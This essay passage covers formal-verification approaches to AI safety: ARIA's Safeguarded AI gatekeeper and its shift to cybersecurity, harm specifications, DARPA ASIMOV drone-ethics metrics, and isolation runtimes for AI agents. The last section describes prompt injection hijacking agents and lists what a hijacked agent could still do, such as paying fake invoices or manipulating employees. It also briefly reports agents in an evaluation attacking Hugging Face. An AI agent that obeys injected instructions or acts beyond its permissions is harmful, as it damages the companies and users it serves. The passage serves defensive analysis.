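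The benchmark gave the models their specifications, so it measures how well they can meet a specification but not whether they can find the right one. Models have often failed at writing specifications, as the TLA+ tests showed. As proofs become easier to produce, the reliability of the program that checks them also matters more. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any flaw in the checker that lets a false proof through, and it lists a verified checker among the components it might fund.

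### The case against transfer

Defense engineers mostly inherited their goals. Armed forces had classification rules long before Bell and LaPadula wrote their model, and NATO had already defined which ground stations may steer a drone when the HACMS team formalized its levels of control. The engineers had to turn a settled goal into a formula, and even that often went wrong. By contrast, no institution has settled what counts as harm to a human in general, or how far a system is responsible for it.

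Several critics defend parts of this argument. Young argues that no specification of harm can be complete, and Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build the world models such proofs would need. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about how AI systems should handle disagreement between people, recommends that researchers report who defines a safety boundary and whether it affects some groups more than others. It adds that when the stakes are high, the choice of boundary may need to be justified through public participation or institutions, because accurate prediction is not enough.

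Someone who thinks the defense method carries over could reply that the goals defense programs inherited were once new. People had to agree on the classification rules and on the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Governments also limit drug doses and pollutants without first agreeing on a definition of harm. This reply works well for narrow domains, where an institution can set a limit and revise it after mistakes, but less well for a catastrophe that would leave no chance to revise it. For now, the objection seems decisive against a proof that an AI system harms nobody, but weak against a proof that a controller keeps a power grid within its limits.

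### How Safeguarded AI turned to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, initially focused on harm in the physical world. Dalrymple's thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed specifications for a particular application. Language models would help experts write the world model and the specifications. Other AI systems would search for proofs and train a controller that was easy to verify. Operators would deploy the controller only after a small, trusted program had checked the proof.

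The thesis gives an example of a specification. In simplified notation, it is

P(∃v: Harmed(v, AI) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, nothing)) < 10⁻⁴,

where v ranges over people. The probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. This is the stricter, joint-event reading of "relative to doing nothing". The formula does not count victims, so a single event that harms a thousand people weighs no more than one that harms a single person.

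Dalrymple left "Harmed" undefined, so whether the formula passes the five questions depends on the definition someone supplies. A grid operator could define it as "v is in a hospital that loses power for more than ten seconds". The operator would own that requirement, and hospitals could report violations. If the definition were "v is worse off in any way", the formula would have all the problems in the last column of the table.

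ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop the program's machine learning, but it cancelled that strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the strand would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the money to the program's tools for modeling and proof.

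ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and shifted that work to cybersecurity. Its program page again cites the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses might not become openly available. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could run to their planned end.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. She adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow, which was another reason for the change. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and because HACMS showed that verified components can withstand determined attackers. Proof effort used to grow too quickly as systems got larger, but she expects AI to change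 that.

None of these explanations mentions difficulty in specifying harm, so it would be wrong to cite the change as an admission that the original goal was impossible. A language that can express limits on harmful outcomes is also still a goal of the new thesis. But ease of specification influenced the choice of targets. ARIA argues in the May call that attacks carried out purely by "sending bits through wires" have a bounded surface, which engineers could in principle describe completely. ARIA also requires each target to have a meaningful security specification.

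The change brought the program closer to HACMS in both subject and staff. Kathleen Fisher, who started and led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to ARIA. Her arrival does not explain the November cancellation, which her predecessor approved, but it may have contributed to the later choice of cybersecurity.

### What ARIA now wants teams to prove

One of ARIA's example targets is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The server must open a session only after a valid login by an authorized user, and it must process or reject every other message without corrupting memory. Published internet standards define the valid messages and their order. A team working on this target would take most of its requirement from those standards, as HACMS did from the NATO standard.

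The May call offered £20 million for work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies a component in six weeks, a separate Red Team attacks it for a week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. ARIA includes attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real attack, or an assumption may fail in use. The Red Team can watch the work throughout, which should help, but one week for several systems at once is short compared with the six weeks HACMS gave its testers.

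ARIA also lists what the proofs will not cover, including attacks that deceive people, configuration mistakes and compromised suppliers. It estimates that 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on deceiving people or compromising a supplier, so even perfect proofs for all the world's software would not prevent most of the cost.

A new round opened on 4 September 2026, with proposals due by 31 October. ARIA again wants machine-checked proofs of key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". It had not yet announced which teams it had chosen from the first round.

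### Eliciting requirements and combining preferences

ARIA funds separate research on who should set a specification and how. In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on public deliberation about acceptable risk, on bargaining between people whose goals conflict, and on adapting the risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation. It later funded six teams, whose backgrounds include economics, law and practical philosophy.

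Ammann's thesis adds tools for drawing requirements out of people, who may know things they have never put into words, or each know only part of what matters. Other tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Showing them these seems sensible, since people in experiments often misjudged formal specifications they read without such help.

Once people have stated their preferences, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose 1,000 people have to agree on the highest acceptable yearly probability of a long power cut. The 900 householders accept one in 100, the 90 factory owners accept one in 1,000, and the 10 patients on home dialysis accept one in 10,000. (The numbers are made up.)

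| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| The middle answer, with one vote per person | 1 in 100 |
| The middle answer, with one vote per group | 1 in 1,000 |
| The strictest answer that any group gives | 1 in 10,000 |

The preferences are the same in every row, but the limits differ by a factor of 100. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that rules for combining preferences reflect different views of what matters. Social choice theory studies such rules. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which ARIA funded under a project on aggregating safety preferences, applies the theory to collective consent. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies it to AI systems, which select one outcome from many as an election selects one candidate. It argues that current systems often ignore the voters or give them no way to vote.

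Even with a good rule, an institution with authority over the grid still has to adopt the limit, explain it to the dialysis patients and take responsibility for the power cuts. Ammann lists this kind of legitimacy among the program's open problems.

### Measuring a drone against ethical principles

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) deals with ethics more directly. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts and stressed that the program does not build weapons. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that ethics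 are hard and quantifying them is even harder, and admitted that nobody knew whether the goal was possible.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed published example in *REBAR*. DARPA funded their work, and several of them are at Kitware, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors, though the paper does not name ASIMOV. They start from the five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which Keller identifies as the US military's own in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. They break these down into 43 testable criteria, then 121 behaviors, then 135 "observables" that a computer can check in a simulation. One observable requires a drone to detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view.

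Each observable has a difficulty between 0 and 100, which depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a drone gets little credit for spotting a vehicle from a high altitude in nearly clear weather. A criterion's score in one run is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the drone passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of observables that it passed.

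Anyone who uses these results needs both the score and the confidence. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50 scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to about 67%.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone in 215 configurations. Its task was to search for military targets, such as a mobile radar. The drone recognized objects well and usually completed its mission, but it did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy scenarios. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

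This result is useful because the drone's high rate of mission success would have hidden the problem. It is a weaker measure of ethics. Rain and altitude make a vehicle harder to see, but they have little to do with whether an attack is justified. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that turning principles into measurements can be subjective, and that their breakdown took a lot of expert labor. A finite set of simulations also can't prove that the drone will behave well in the next one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, adds that benchmarks cannot resolve disputes about moral responsibility, lawful action or human dignity.

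ASIMOV has an advantage over a general definition of harm because the Department of Defense has adopted the five principles, and a chain of command can decide what they mean on a mission. An AI assistant that millions of people use for different purposes has no commander whose intent could settle a disputed case.

### What isolation can do for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. According to OpenAI, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so containing agents is already a practical problem. Isolation is attractive because nobody has to define harm or know the agent's goals.

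ARIA's May call describes a runtime in which each agent has its own compartment. An agent can use only the tools, files and network addresses for which it holds a capability, an unforgeable token of the kind seL4 uses. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken control of the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The seL4 kernel could provide the foundation, but nobody has yet built and verified the layer above it that would handle an agent's tools and files.

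Suppose a company's agent can read a folder of invoices and request payments, but has no capability for the payroll database. A proof about the runtime would show that no text in any invoice can make the agent read the payroll. It would not rule out the agent requesting payment for a fake invoice, because the agent is meant to request payments.

Capabilities can also combine in ways their owner did not intend. If the company gives the same agent access to the web, the policy contains the flows Invoices ⇝ Agent and Agent ⇝ Web, so the agent could publish every invoice without violating the policy. The company could use separate agents for the two tasks and put a filter between them, but someone would then have to specify what the filter lets through, as with the Bypass in Rushby's encryption device. If the agents also share a folder or a message board, the policy has to include those flows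 too.

ARIA also proposes routing every message, tool request and other output through a fixed series of checks, and proving that no path avoids them. ARIA stresses that this proof would cover only the route, not the quality of the checks. Engineers could also verify a check that blocks any payment above £1,000, because it has an exact specification. But a check for harmful advice would probably rely on a trained classifier, and nobody has a formula for which advice is harmful.

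| What a hijacked agent tries to do | Does isolation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Read a file for which it has no capability | Yes |
| Connect to an address that is not on its list | Yes |
| Send a message that skips the checks | Yes, if the proof covers every output path |
| Pay a fake invoice with its own payment tool | No |
| Give a user dangerous advice | Only if one of the checks recognizes it |
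| Persuade an employee to give it the payroll file | No |

The last case is difficult because the employee is allowed to open the file and the agent is allowed to send messages. ARIA's call excludes this kind of deception from the attacks its proofs should cover. A company can reduce the danger by giving the agent less authority, for example by letting it fill in forms but not write freely to staff. That is easy for an agent that processes invoices but much harder for a general assistant, which people value because it can read their documents, search the web and write to anyone.
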